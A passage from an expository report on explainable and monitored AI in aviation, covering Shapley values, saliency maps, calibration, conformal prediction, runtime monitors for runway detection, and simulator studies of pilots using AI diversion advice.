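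Suppose the diversion score depends only on stopping margin and flight time, and Alder is the reference. The software runs the network on four combinations:

- Alder's margin and Alder's flight time score 60.
- Birch's margin and Alder's flight time score 90.
- Alder's margin and Birch's flight time score 50.
- Birch's margin and Birch's flight time score 84.

With two factors, each weight is one half, so

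margin: ½ × (90 − 60) + ½ × (84 − 50) = +32,

flight time: ½ × (50 − 60) + ½ × (84 − 90) = −8.

The two values add up to 24, which is exactly Birch's lead over Alder. These are the numbers in the full explanation.

Shapley values depend on the choice of reference. Many tools compare a case with a typical example from the training data rather than with a specific alternative. If the typical airport also had a margin of 1,100 metres but was 40 minutes away and scored 75, the margin would get a Shapley value of zero, and flight time would get all 9 points of Birch's lead over the typical airport. The display would suggest that Birch came first because it was close, although the crew can see that Alder is closer. The arithmetic would be correct, but it would not explain why the crew should fly past Alder, which is what they want to know.

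Two of the four combinations also describe airports that don't exist. That does little harm here, but real factors are often linked. A strong headwind shortens the landing distance, for example, so combining one airport's wind with another's landing distance could describe something physically impossible, and the network's score for it would still go into the average. The number of combinations also doubles with each added factor. With 16 factors, the number of categories in DLR's prototype, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations for each airport, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample.

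### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input:

saliency of input j = ∂(output) ÷ ∂(input j).

For a camera image, the result is a picture in which the most influential pixels are bright. For a diversion, it could be a row of bars.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a network to steer a simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone in a square 40 nautical miles across. At each step the aircraft could turn 5 degrees left or right, or go straight. In the bar chart explaining the network's choices, the bars for the zone's coordinates were the longest near the zone, and the bar for distance to the target was the longest later. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift of priority from safety to reaching the goal.

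This interpretation may be wrong. In the setup they describe, the zone is at the centre of the square. If it stayed there throughout training, the network could not have learned how its output should change when the zone moves. It could have learned to avoid the zone solely from the aircraft positions that led to penalties, and the long bars could be a by-product of weights that nothing in training would have corrected. Moving the zone and checking whether the aircraft still avoids it would help to test this.

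Saliency can also miss an important factor. Suppose the diversion network gives the maximum score to any stopping margin above 1,000 metres. Birch has a margin of 1,100 metres, so a few metres more or less would not change its score, and the saliency of the margin is zero. But cutting the margin to 200 metres would lower Birch's score by 34 points. A pilot who saw an empty bar for the margin would naturally conclude that the runway had no effect on the score.

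Some saliency methods for images barely depend on the trained model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image networks with random ones. The maps from plain gradients changed, as they should, but two popular refinements produced nearly the same maps as before. Those maps looked convincing because they outlined the objects neatly. It would be easy to trust a misleading map from a runway detector for the same reason, because a map that traces the edges of the runway looks right whether or not the network used them.

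### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. If the score rises steadily with stopping margin up to 1,000 metres, the assistant could tell the crew that Alder would rank above Birch with a margin of more than 840 metres. Alder's margin is 200 metres, so the crew would know that the ranking isn't close.

This kind of statement is the easiest to verify. An engineer can enter the changed margin, run the network again and see whether Alder comes first. The result doesn't depend on a reference airport or an average over combinations. But it holds only for that one change. The network might respond to margin in this case and still be strongly biased toward large airports, which would appear only if someone also varied airport size.

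Every recommendation also has many counterfactuals. Birch would lose first place to Cedar if the flight to Birch took more than 8 minutes longer than expected. This is as true as a counterfactual about the length of Alder's runway and perhaps more useful, because the crew can't lengthen the runway but may well meet a storm on the way to Birch. A designer would do best to choose changes that could plausibly happen in the next half hour.

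### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, she reasoned, nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which.

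Cantero and colleagues list linear regression, decision trees, rule-based methods and additive models among the interpretable kinds. A weighted sum is a simple case:

score = (weight of margin × points for margin) + (weight of flight time × points for flight time) + …

Each term in a weighted sum is exactly what that factor contributed to the score, so an explanation that reports the terms is valid with almost no extra work. DLR's prototype works similarly, weighting its factors according to whether the crew select general, medical, technical or land-as-soon-as-possible mode. A designer still has to put the important terms on the display. The prototype favours airports ahead of the aircraft, partly because the aircraft keeps moving while the crew decide. Niermann and colleagues also found that pilots accept these airports more readily, especially those within about 30 degrees of the current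 heading. A crew whose best option is behind them would want to know about this preference.

The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate, and both Cantero and colleagues and Mehmeti and colleagues describe this trade-off. Rudin disputes it for data whose inputs already have a meaning, and a diversion assistant has such inputs, including metres of runway and minutes of flight. Her argument is much weaker for camera images, because no short list of rules will find a runway in millions of pixels. In its objectives, EASA allows either kind of model and asks the applicant to ensure that the explanation is valid, which is reasonable because it has to regulate both. But without an agreed test for EXP-17, an applicant with a neural network could offer a convincing but invalid explanation, and EASA would have no standard method for rejecting it.

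For diversions, a transparent ranking is probably the better design, with learned models used only where they clearly help, such as in forecasting the wind at Birch. The system would show the crew exactly how the forecast affected the ranking, but not how the network produced the forecast.

An exact account can still be too long. Sixteen factors at a dozen words each would take about 48 seconds to read, during which the aircraft would fly about 6 nautical miles. DLR's prototype has a compare mode that greys out factors that are the same at all three airports and moves them to the end of the table. *DLR Project NICo* (2025) reports that pilots who used the assistant in a test scenario experienced little workload. In an urgent landing, even that table may be more than a crew can read. A shorter version would then have to leave factors out, but if the score is a weighted sum, the software can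 add up the missing terms and display how much they changed the score.

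## How a system reports doubt about its own output

A landing aid can draw a neat runway outline in the wrong place, and a diversion assistant can give true reasons for a poor recommendation. The crew therefore need some indication of how far to rely on each output. In Issue 02, EASA asks for one signal that shows whether the system's inputs lie inside its operational design domain (ODD) and another that shows whether confidence in the output is high enough.

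### Inputs and confidence

Objective EXP-05 covers checks on the inputs. Under EXP-04 and EXP-07, the system should also estimate its confidence in each output, either from measurements or by calculating uncertainty, and compare that confidence with a specified minimum. EXP-06 adds a check that outputs stay within expected performance limits. Under EXP-08, all three checks should be recorded, which would help an investigator find out whether the crew should have had a warning.

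The easiest part of an ODD to monitor is a list of ranges. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives one for a runway detection experiment. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with no more than 10 degrees of bank. Conventional software needs only one comparison to establish that an aircraft 5 nautical miles away is outside the ODD.

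EASA also wants a check on the distribution of the inputs, because a combination of values can be unusual even when each is within its range. An aircraft 150 metres from the runway with 10 degrees of bank and 10 degrees of yaw passes every range check in the experiment, but a training set may contain almost no examples like it. The distance has to come from a source other than the camera. If the software calculated it from the network's output, an error in locating the runway could make the aircraft appear to be inside the domain.

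The two signals can disagree, so a landing aid needs both.

| | Confidence adequate | Confidence low |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Normal use, though errors remain possible | Worn markings on an otherwise ordinary approach |
| Outside the ODD | A precise-looking position in conditions that nobody tested | Clear grounds for not using the output |

The bottom left case is the most dangerous for a crew who see only the confidence figure.

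### Why a raw score is not a probability

Many neural networks output a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, several of whom work at Airbus, tested two such networks on runway images. Each network draws a box around the runway and gives it a confidence score, which is the product of a score for the presence of any object and a score for that object being a runway. For example, scores of 0.95 and 0.98 give a confidence of 0.93. They warn that this number often overstates or understates the real uncertainty.

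A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a network has to choose between "runway" and "taxiway", and its internal scores for them are 4 and 0. A standard formula converts these into a confidence of

e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e⁰) ≈ 0.982.

If every internal score were doubled, the network would still choose the same answer for every image, so its accuracy would stay the same, but its confidence in this example would rise to 0.9997. Training can push the scores up in this way because the loss function keeps falling as confidence in the labelled answers grows, even after the network gets nearly all of them right.

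The score also concerns whether the box contains a runway, while a crew on approach need to know how far the calculated position could be from the real one. One of the networks got 96.9 out of 100 on a standard detection measure, but 0.8 when Zouzou and colleagues also required the box to contain the whole runway. That requirement matters because the next stage of the software looks for the runway's corners only inside the box.

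### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the outputs are right. Of all outputs with a confidence of 90%, about 90% should be correct. A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort test outputs into groups with similar confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of outputs in group b and N is the total. The following numbers are illustrative.

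| Outputs in group | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 98% | 570 | 95% | 3 points |
| 300 | 85% | 225 | 75% | 10 points |
| 100 | 60% | 55 | 55% | 5 points |

ECE = 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.053.

The confidence is therefore about 5 percentage points too high on average. A low ECE doesn't make the confidence useful, though. This network is right on 850 of 1,000 images, so if it gave every image a confidence of 85%, its ECE would be zero, but a pilot could not use the confidence to tell a good output from a bad one. ECE is also a poor measure of rare failures. If a system has 99.99% confidence in outputs that are right 99.9% of the time, its ECE is only 0.0009, but it fails ten times as often as the confidence implies.

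For a runway position, engineers need a calibrated error size more than a calibrated yes or no. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained networks to output a position for each runway corner together with a standard deviation, σ, which describes the likely spread of the error. Airbus's Acubed supported the work. In its standard form, the cost function for one coordinate is

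cost = ½ × (error ÷ σ)² + ln σ.

The first term raises the loss when σ is small and the error is large, and the second raises it as σ grows, whatever the error. With an error of 2 pixels, the loss is 2.0 for a σ of 1 pixel, 1.2 for 2 pixels and 1.5 for 4, so training favours a σ close to the actual error.

On images similar to the training data, the uncertainty estimates were nearly calibrated but slightly overconfident, with a typical σ of about 1 pixel. Valentin and colleagues suggest enlarging σ by about 20% for safety-critical use. They also looked at sharpness, meaning how small the stated uncertainty is, because a perfectly calibrated network could still make errors too large for landing.

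### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a model's output, and the margin comes with a statistical guarantee. It works with a model that is already trained. For one side of a runway box, the steps are:

1. Engineers set aside calibration images that played no part in training, say 99 of them.
2. For each image, they measure how far the side would have to move outwards to take in the real runway.
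3. They sort the 99 distances. For a 90% guarantee, they take the 90th smallest, which might be 8 pixels.
4. In use, the software moves that side outwards by 8 pixels on every new image.

The reasoning is simple. If the new image is the same sort of image as the other 99, its distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it ranks among the lowest 90 is therefore 90%. In general, for a chosen error rate α,

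P(the real runway lies inside the enlarged box) ≥ 1 − α.

Zouzou and colleagues divided the total allowed error rate equally among the four sides of the box. They set the total at α = 0.3, a target of 70%, and the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of cases. Enlarging the boxes moved the sides by 7 to 12 pixels on average. With the enlarged boxes, the network that had scored 0.8 on the stricter detection measure scored up to 57.

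A 70% guarantee would be far too weak for landing, and stronger guarantees require much more data. For a box with four sides, the method needs at least 4 ÷ α − 1 calibration images, where α is the allowed error rate. That is 13 images for a 70% guarantee, 3,999 for 99.9%, and 399,999 for an error rate of one in 100,000. The study's whole test set has 2,315 images. Stronger guarantees would also make the boxes larger, because the margin would depend on the worst few errors in the calibration set.

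The guarantee depends on the assumption that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. An approach to a new airport breaks this assumption if none of the calibration images look like it, and so does a lens that has become dirty since calibration. Successive video frames are also a problem, because a thousand images from one approach contain much less information than a thousand from different approaches.

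Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all images. Suppose 90% of images are clear and 10% have glare. A system that covers the runway in 75% of the clear images and 25% of those with glare still reaches 70% overall. A pilot flying into a low sun would be relying on a figure that mostly reflects performance on clear images. Engineers can calibrate separately for glare if they have enough images of it.

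### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Valentin and colleagues point out that a calibrated network can still be wrong with high confidence on an image unlike its training data. A separate check therefore has to detect unfamiliar conditions.

One way is to measure how close the current conditions are to recorded ones. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build an ODD like this at DLR. Each recorded condition gets a closeness value that falls from 1 towards 0 as the current condition moves away from it. The software combines the values as

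closeness to the ODD = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)…

With two recorded conditions nearby, at 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The system counts as inside the ODD if the result exceeds a threshold. Engineers decide what share of normal conditions they can accept excluding by mistake, then set the threshold by a conformal method. The team avoided using a neural network as the detector because it would need its own assurance and ODD.

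This suits measured quantities such as height, speed and visibility better than raw images. Two photographs of the same runway taken a metre apart can differ in nearly every pixel, so comparing pixels is a poor way to judge whether two scenes are similar. For images, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* lists methods that estimate uncertainty without using the network's own score, such as an ensemble of separately trained networks. Disagreement among the networks suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Running several networks takes more computing power, and if they all learned from the same images, they may all make the same mistake, such as picking the wrong strip of tarmac.

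The same study describes consistency checks, which need more knowledge of the task but are easier to understand. They can flag a runway box with impossible proportions, or a runway that disappears and reappears between frames. An engineer can explain such an alert to a pilot in one sentence.

### Cross-checks and safety nets

The runway's known shape provides a stronger consistency check. Valentin and colleagues adapted a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find a faulty satellite signal. The software calculates the aircraft position that best fits the four runway corners the network detected, then works out where the corners should appear from that position. Large differences between the detected and calculated corners mean that no aircraft position fits. In one image, the network had put the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, and the check rejected the network's output.

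Four corners supply eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so only two coordinates' worth of information is left for checking. The software divides the differences by the network's stated uncertainties, squares them and adds them up. If the uncertainties are accurate, the probability that a good output exceeds a threshold t is

P(false alarm) = e^(−t ÷ 2).

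A threshold of 9.2 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the real errors are 20% larger than the network's reported uncertainty, the rate rises to e^(−9.2 ÷ (2 × 1.44)), or about 4%.

Overstating the uncertainty, σ, makes the check less sensitive, because a larger σ makes the same error look less significant. This reduces false alarms but also causes the check to miss more failures. Valentin and colleagues prefer slightly overstated uncertainty because they say it keeps the check sensitive, but their own description of the test implies the opposite.

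Valentin and colleagues also moved the far corners by 184 metres in all the validation images, and the check clearly separated these images from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the check can detect one type of error. But if glare moved all four corners three pixels to the left, a slightly different heading would account for the shift, and the corners would fit almost perfectly. They acknowledge that the check fails completely when the corner errors are perfectly correlated.

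An independent sensor can expose such an error. Suppose the camera puts the aircraft 12 metres left of the centreline with a σ of 3 metres, and satellite navigation puts it on the centreline with a σ of 4. The expected spread of the difference is

√(3² + 4²) = 5 metres,

so the two positions are 2.4 standard deviations apart. If both systems were working normally, a gap that large would occur about 1.6% of the time. The designer has to decide whether that justifies an alert.

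A conventional safety net also replaces the bad output. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built one for simplified collision-avoidance systems, which advise a pilot to turn, climb or descend. A table contains the correct advice for every combination of inputs on a grid, but full-size tables are too big for current aircraft computers. A neural network stores a compressed version that is right for at least 97% of the entries. Engineers run the network on every entry and store the correct advice for those it gets wrong in a small correction table. In flight, the software checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

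The combination is correct at every point on the grid, but not necessarily between the points. It requires knowing the right answers beforehand, and nobody has a table of correct runway positions for every possible image, so a safety net for a landing aid would have to be cruder. It might reject a camera position that jumps 50 metres between frames, or one whose height does not match the radio altimeter reading.

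### How many alerts are real

Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is bad. A monitor catches 99% of the bad outputs and gives a false alarm on 1% of the good ones. Over a million outputs, the results are:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad output | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Good output | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 9% of the alerts (990 of 10,980) are real. Ten in a million outputs, or 1 in 100,000, are bad but trigger no alert. The monitor gives so many false alerts because good outputs outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1.

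If each output stands for one approach, a pilot who flies 400 approaches a year would get about four alerts a year, and only one alert every two and a half years would be real. Most pilots would learn that the alert is usually false. EASA (2026) warns that people may trust AI outputs too little as well as too much, and the same applies to alerts about those outputs. If crews ignored half the alerts, 505 bad outputs in a million would get through instead of 10.

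| False-alarm rate | False alerts per million outputs | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 91% |

The table's figures hold if the monitor still catches 99% of bad outputs. Raising the alert threshold to avoid false alarms usually makes a monitor miss more failures, so reaching the bottom row requires a better monitor.

Pilots can tolerate a system whose alerts are mostly false if responding to them does little harm. Christensen and colleagues report that today's collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, often gives false alerts that add to workload. Pilots still have standing instructions to follow its commands, because an unnecessary climb does little harm compared with a collision. Abandoning a landing takes more fuel, time and work than a climb. A false-alarm rate of 1% would add 10 abandoned landings per 1,000 approaches,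 while airlines currently abandon only a few per 1,000.

Even a low false-alarm rate per image can produce many false alarms per approach. At 140 knots, the last 3 nautical miles take about 77 seconds. A system that processes 30 images a second would analyse about 2,300 images in that time, and a 1% false-alarm rate per image would mean about 23 false alarms on every approach. Designers can require several bad images in a row before the system alerts the crew, but this also delays real alerts.

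### Why the multiplication can fail

One unflagged bad output per 100,000 approaches is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour if flights average two hours. That would meet the target for a major failure condition but is 50 times too high for a hazardous one. Some bad outputs would do no harm, since a crew in clear weather can see the runway. For landings in poor visibility, though, designers would want a lower figure, and a second monitor that also catches 99% seems to provide it:

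1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million.

This is correct only if the second monitor misses 1% of the failures that the first one missed. Suppose instead that a tenth of all bad outputs come from glare. Both monitors use the same camera, and both miss the same half of the glare failures. They each miss 1% of the other failures, independently. The share of bad outputs that gets past one monitor is

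0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059,

and the share that gets past both is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.050.

The second monitor reduces unflagged failures from 59 to 50 in a million, far less than the hundredfold reduction expected from simply multiplying the two monitors' miss rates. Tests with little glare would not have revealed the problem, because each monitor would have caught about 99% of the failures in them.

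Designers gain more from adding a different kind of evidence than from checking the same camera image again. A radio altimeter doesn't depend on light, so glare that affects the camera is unlikely to affect the altimeter too, although the altimeter can't detect a sideways error.

### Showing doubt to a pilot

Two EASA objectives cover what happens after a monitor detects a problem. Under EXP-18, training and instructions should include procedures for handling the results of both kinds of monitoring. Under EXP-19, the end user should get information about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them. EASA suggests no means of compliance for either, so Airbus would have to propose the display, the procedure and the evidence that crews can use them.

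| Form | Illustrative display | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Confidence 84% | Shows gradual change | The pilot has to know what 84% refers to and how low is too low |
| Colour | Amber runway outline | Quick to notice | Hides the size and cause of the problem |
| Error bounds | Position ±6 m | Uses a unit the pilot can compare with the runway width | Takes time to interpret, and misleads if the bounds are wrong |
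| Withdrawal | Outline removed, with "CAMERA POSITION LOST" | Keeps the crew from following a doubtful output | Removes help suddenly, perhaps because of a false alarm |

Some evidence suggests that updating confidence information during a task helps pilots. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter reported a simulator experiment in which instructor pilots used a decision aid for icing. Pilots who saw continuous updates of the aid's confidence had fewer icing-related stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability, and they were more likely to reverse their first response when it was wrong. However, the experiment doesn't show that a percentage is better than error bounds for a landing.

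Airbus crews already use error bounds in navigation. The flight management system can show the estimated position error next to the required accuracy, and label the result "high" or "low". This is a good model for a camera-based landing aid when the aircraft is far from the runway and the crew have time to compare position sources. Close to the ground, the software should itself compare the error with the limit and give the crew a simple instruction. Today's Airbus cockpits have a red autoland light that comes on for certain failures in the last 200 feet of an automatic landing. Pilots train to abandon the landing when they see it, unless they can see enough outside to continue.

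A system that withdraws its guidance needs a rule for restoring it. On Air France 447, the flight director bars disappeared and later came back with no indication of whether the crew could rely on them. A landing aid could avoid this by staying off until the crew selected it again. It should also show the crew whether it has lost its position estimate or the approach is outside its operational design domain (ODD), because they might be able to bring the approach back within the ODD by levelling the wings or waiting until the aircraft is closer.

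Sometimes the aircraft can respond safely without waiting for a person to interpret the doubt. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* includes a DLR demonstration of an aborted landing at a vertiport, a landing site for air taxis, where dummies stood in for people on the ground. An airliner's autopilot could similarly start a climb after an alert, but the crew would still need to know at once that the landing had been abandoned. At Level 1, where the pilot makes every decision, the procedure has to set out how to respond to the alert. A short procedure might require the pilot to compare the camera with the other position sources above 300 metres, and below that to abandon the landing unless the runway is in sight.

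## What tests of AI advice found with pilots

Pilots who have tried AI advice in simulators mostly like it, but few experiments have measured whether it improves their decisions. The most informative experiment, with 32 professional pilots, suggests that recommendations can speed up decisions but also make pilots overlook something the system doesn't account for. Many other studies mainly recorded opinions, which help designers but are weak evidence about safety because a pilot can like a display and still be misled by it.

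### What pilots expected

*Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021) reports interviews with three test pilots and a former airline pilot. All four could imagine AI helping to diagnose faults or suggesting options. They worried less about the interface than about the system failing to handle a flight that departs from its plan. The crew would then have to dismiss unsuitable alerts or type in missing information when they were already busy. Researchers call this clumsy automation, meaning automation that reduces work in quiet periods but adds to it in busy ones.

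The pilots wanted reasons mainly when the system's advice differed from their own view. One said that a captain can learn what a young co-pilot is capable of by talking to them, and asked how an AI would tell a crew how good it was. Four interviews are too few to show how common these concerns are, but several of them came up again in later experiments.

### The FOR-DEC method

Many airlines train pilots to make decisions with a method called FOR-DEC. The table applies it to the earlier example of a diversion after a hydraulic failure.

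| Step | What the crew do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Establish what has happened and how much time they have | One hydraulic system has failed, and the aircraft needs 2,300 m of runway |
| Options | List what they could do | Alder, Birch or Cedar |
| Risks and benefits | Compare the options | Alder is closer, but Birch has more runway to spare |
| Decision | Choose | Birch |
| Execution | Carry out the choice and divide the tasks | One pilot flies while the other tells air traffic control |
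| Check | Find out whether the choice still holds | The wind at Birch has not changed |

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Recommendations* that the dash in the name marks a pause for reflection before the decision. A system that opens with "Birch" reverses the order, so the crew start with a decision and work back through the facts to look for problems with it.

Kairós Aeroespacial named its cockpit system, FOR-DEC AI, after the method. Ryan reports that EASA chose it as one of 10 finalists from 50 entries for its first "AI Olympics" in September 2026, and that conference attendees voted on the medals. Being a finalist is therefore not evidence that crews decide better with the system. Kairós says that crews will be able to trace the system's reasoning and that the pilot remains the decision-maker. Both are design aims. The second offers less protection than it seems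 to, because the pilots in the 2024 experiment also made every decision themselves and the advice still appears to have influenced them.

### The Intelligent Pilot Advisory System

DLR has been developing the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS) since 2021. It is a research prototype that helps crews choose an alternate airport in an emergency, and it covers the first three steps of FOR-DEC. The crew use it as follows:

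1. IPAS recognises a technical fault and displays how it affects the flight and what the alternate airport must offer.
2. It lists airports with an overall rating and six coloured icons, for distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations.
3. A pilot who selects an airport sees the individual factors behind the rating, with their values and colours.

*Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* (Würfel and Flemisch, 2024) describes an interface that shows pilots pieces of information from IPAS's calculation without explaining the algorithm. Pilots use their own knowledge to work out why an airport scored well. This gives them less to read, but they can also infer the wrong reason.

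Seven airline pilots tried IPAS in an A321 simulator with five emergencies. Small green and red arrows showed how much weight the AI gave each factor. Some pilots thought the arrows showed a trend, so they could have read an arrow beside the wind as a forecast. Pilots also disagreed about whether red meant that a value was outside the aircraft's limits or only that the AI had rated the value as bad. That difference could determine whether a crew thinks it is allowed to land.

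The same pilots generally said they could understand the AI's information and that IPAS helped them consider more options. Their misreadings show that a pilot's own report of understanding is not enough, so testers should also ask what each symbol means. The study had no group without IPAS, so it can't show whether the system improved their choices. Würfel and Flemisch planned that comparison for later. *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit* (Djartov and Würfel, 2025) also reports that pilots found IPAS helpful, but this too is a finding about their opinions.

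### Extra explanations and trust

A second IPAS study did have a comparison group. Ternus (2024), in *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, adapted the system for normal flights and tested it with 18 pilots who had Airbus licences. On one simulated flight to Munich, the crosswind rose above the airline's limit, and on the other, snow threatened to close both runways. All the pilots saw messages about these events, but only nine could open extra pages with the data source, a confidence level and details of each airport.

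The table gives average scores after the second flight.

| Measure | With extra pages | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Usability, out of 100 | 77.2 | 76.1 |
| Trust questionnaire for computer systems, 1 to 5 | 3.43 | 3.26 |
| "I trust the system", in substance, 1 to 5 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| Enough information to trust the system adequately, 1 to 5 | 3.78 | 2.67 |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. If one pilot were picked at random from each group, the pilot with the extra pages would have given the higher rating about 76% of the time, counting ties as half. Even this result could be chance. Ternus put four general questions about trust to both groups after each of two flights, making eight comparisons. If the pages had no effect and the answers were independent, the probability of at least one "significant" difference would be

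1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%.

The result is plausible anyway, since pilots who get more information will probably say they have more. But it doesn't show that their trust was better placed. Ternus and aviation experts wrote the system's messages by hand, and the study did not score the pilots' decisions. To find out whether transparency helps pilots trust a system the right amount, researchers need to have the system give wrong answers some of the time and see whether pilots notice.

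Sixteen of the 18 pilots said they would like to use IPAS regularly. Fourteen wanted more explanation, including seven of the nine who already had the extra pages. However, several pilots in that group forgot they could tap a message to open its explanation, and did so only after a reminder. Most wanted to know where the data came from but were unsure what they would gain from the confidence level.

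IPAS was the cockpit part of LOKI, a DLR project on cooperation between people and AI in aviation. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) summarises the results. In air traffic control, a human and a digital controller together handled up to 25% more traffic than a sector's current maximum. For IPAS, the summary describes what the system is meant to do but gives no measured effect on pilots. LOKI's researchers concluded that trust depends on more than performance, and recommended clear information about an AI's limits, suitable training and gradual introduction.

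### A recommendation that left out traffic

The 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues also has the closest ties to Airbus. One author worked at Airbus Defence and Space, and the pilots flew a simulated A320 with a diversion assistant on a tablet. The assistant ranked airports with a hand-tuned formula, so the experiment tested how pilots reacted to advice, not the quality of a learned model.

The researchers divided 32 pilots into four groups of eight. One group had only a table of airport data. Another got up to three recommended airports once an emergency began. A third had continuous support, which highlighted possible problems in yellow and red throughout the flight but gave no recommendations. The fourth had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

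In the scenario that tested over-reliance, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The assistant recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, but other flights bound for Hamburg were already taking up the space there. The assistant had no traffic data, and the researchers had told every pilot that it used only the information in its table. The researchers counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic.

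| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations made the poor choice six times as often as those with only the table. To see how easily chance could produce this, suppose that the recommendations had no effect and that the same seven of these 16 pilots would have chosen Hanover in either group. The probability that random assignment would put at least six of the seven in the recommendation group is

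[C(8,6) × C(8,1) + C(8,7) × C(8,0)] ÷ C(16,7) = 232 ÷ 11,440 ≈ 2%,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k pilots from n. This is below the usual 5% threshold, but the researchers made three such comparisons. A strict correction would lower the threshold to about 1.7%, and the result would just miss it.

The effect also looks smaller in the last column of the table. Two of the pilots with only the table avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer, without mentioning traffic, so their sound choice was partly luck. Five pilots in that group thought of the traffic, compared with two in the recommendation group, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 16% of the time. The sixfold difference therefore probably overstates how much recommendations narrow a pilot's thinking.

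How the pilots worked does support the effect. In the recommendation group, none of the five who started from the assistant's suggestions ruled out Hanover because of traffic, while two of the three who ignored the suggestions and looked for their own options ruled it out for that reason.

Highlights could also mislead. The assistant marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots who saw only the table barely commented on the same data. Those who saw the red marks knew the runways were acceptable but found the colour hard to ignore, and one said the colour was why they had looked at Hanover.

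Another scenario shows why such studies need a group without AI. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the assistant recommended Casablanca. Pilots the researchers consulted beforehand said they would prefer Faro or Tenerife. In the experiment, 31 of 32 pilots chose Casablanca. Seven of the eight pilots who saw no recommendation or highlights also chose it, because it was about ten minutes closer than Faro. Without that group, the pilots could easily have seemed to be deferring to the assistant.

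### Decision time and workload

Zhang and colleagues measured the time from when pilots opened the assistant, or switched it to emergency mode, to when they announced an airport. The assistant's effect on this time depended on the emergency.

| Scenario | Difference in decision time |
|---|---|
| Engine failure | Compared with the table only: 85 seconds faster with recommendations, 99 with continuous support and 119 with both |
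| Heart attack | 82 seconds faster with both than with recommendations alone |
| Airport closure | No clear difference |

The 85-second and 82-second differences are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pilots given only recommendations were no faster than those given only continuous support, because they spent time checking the recommendations. Pilots given both had often picked a likely airport during normal flight and used the recommendation to confirm it. The measured time excluded this preparation, so some of the time they saved in the emergency came from work they had done earlier. Preparing early is still worthwhile if pilots have little else to do during cruise.

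The experiment did not measure workload, but a study of AIR-DA, an assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing, did. DLR (2025) put 21 commercial pilots through three situations, each once with AIR-DA and once without, and recorded their workload, situational awareness, eye movements and decisions. DLR had not yet evaluated the data when it announced the end of the tests in November 2025. Testing the same pilots with and without AIR-DA removes differences in skill between groups, but pilots may do better the second time because they recognise the situation.

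Other trials in 2025 covered more of the flight. Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that helps pilots keep an approach stable. Honeywell, DLR and others tested a digital co-pilot on crewed flights with simulated emergencies, as described in DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*. A successful flight trial shows that the equipment works in the air, but researchers also need comparable flights without it to find out whether it reduces workload.

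### Pilots under sudden stress

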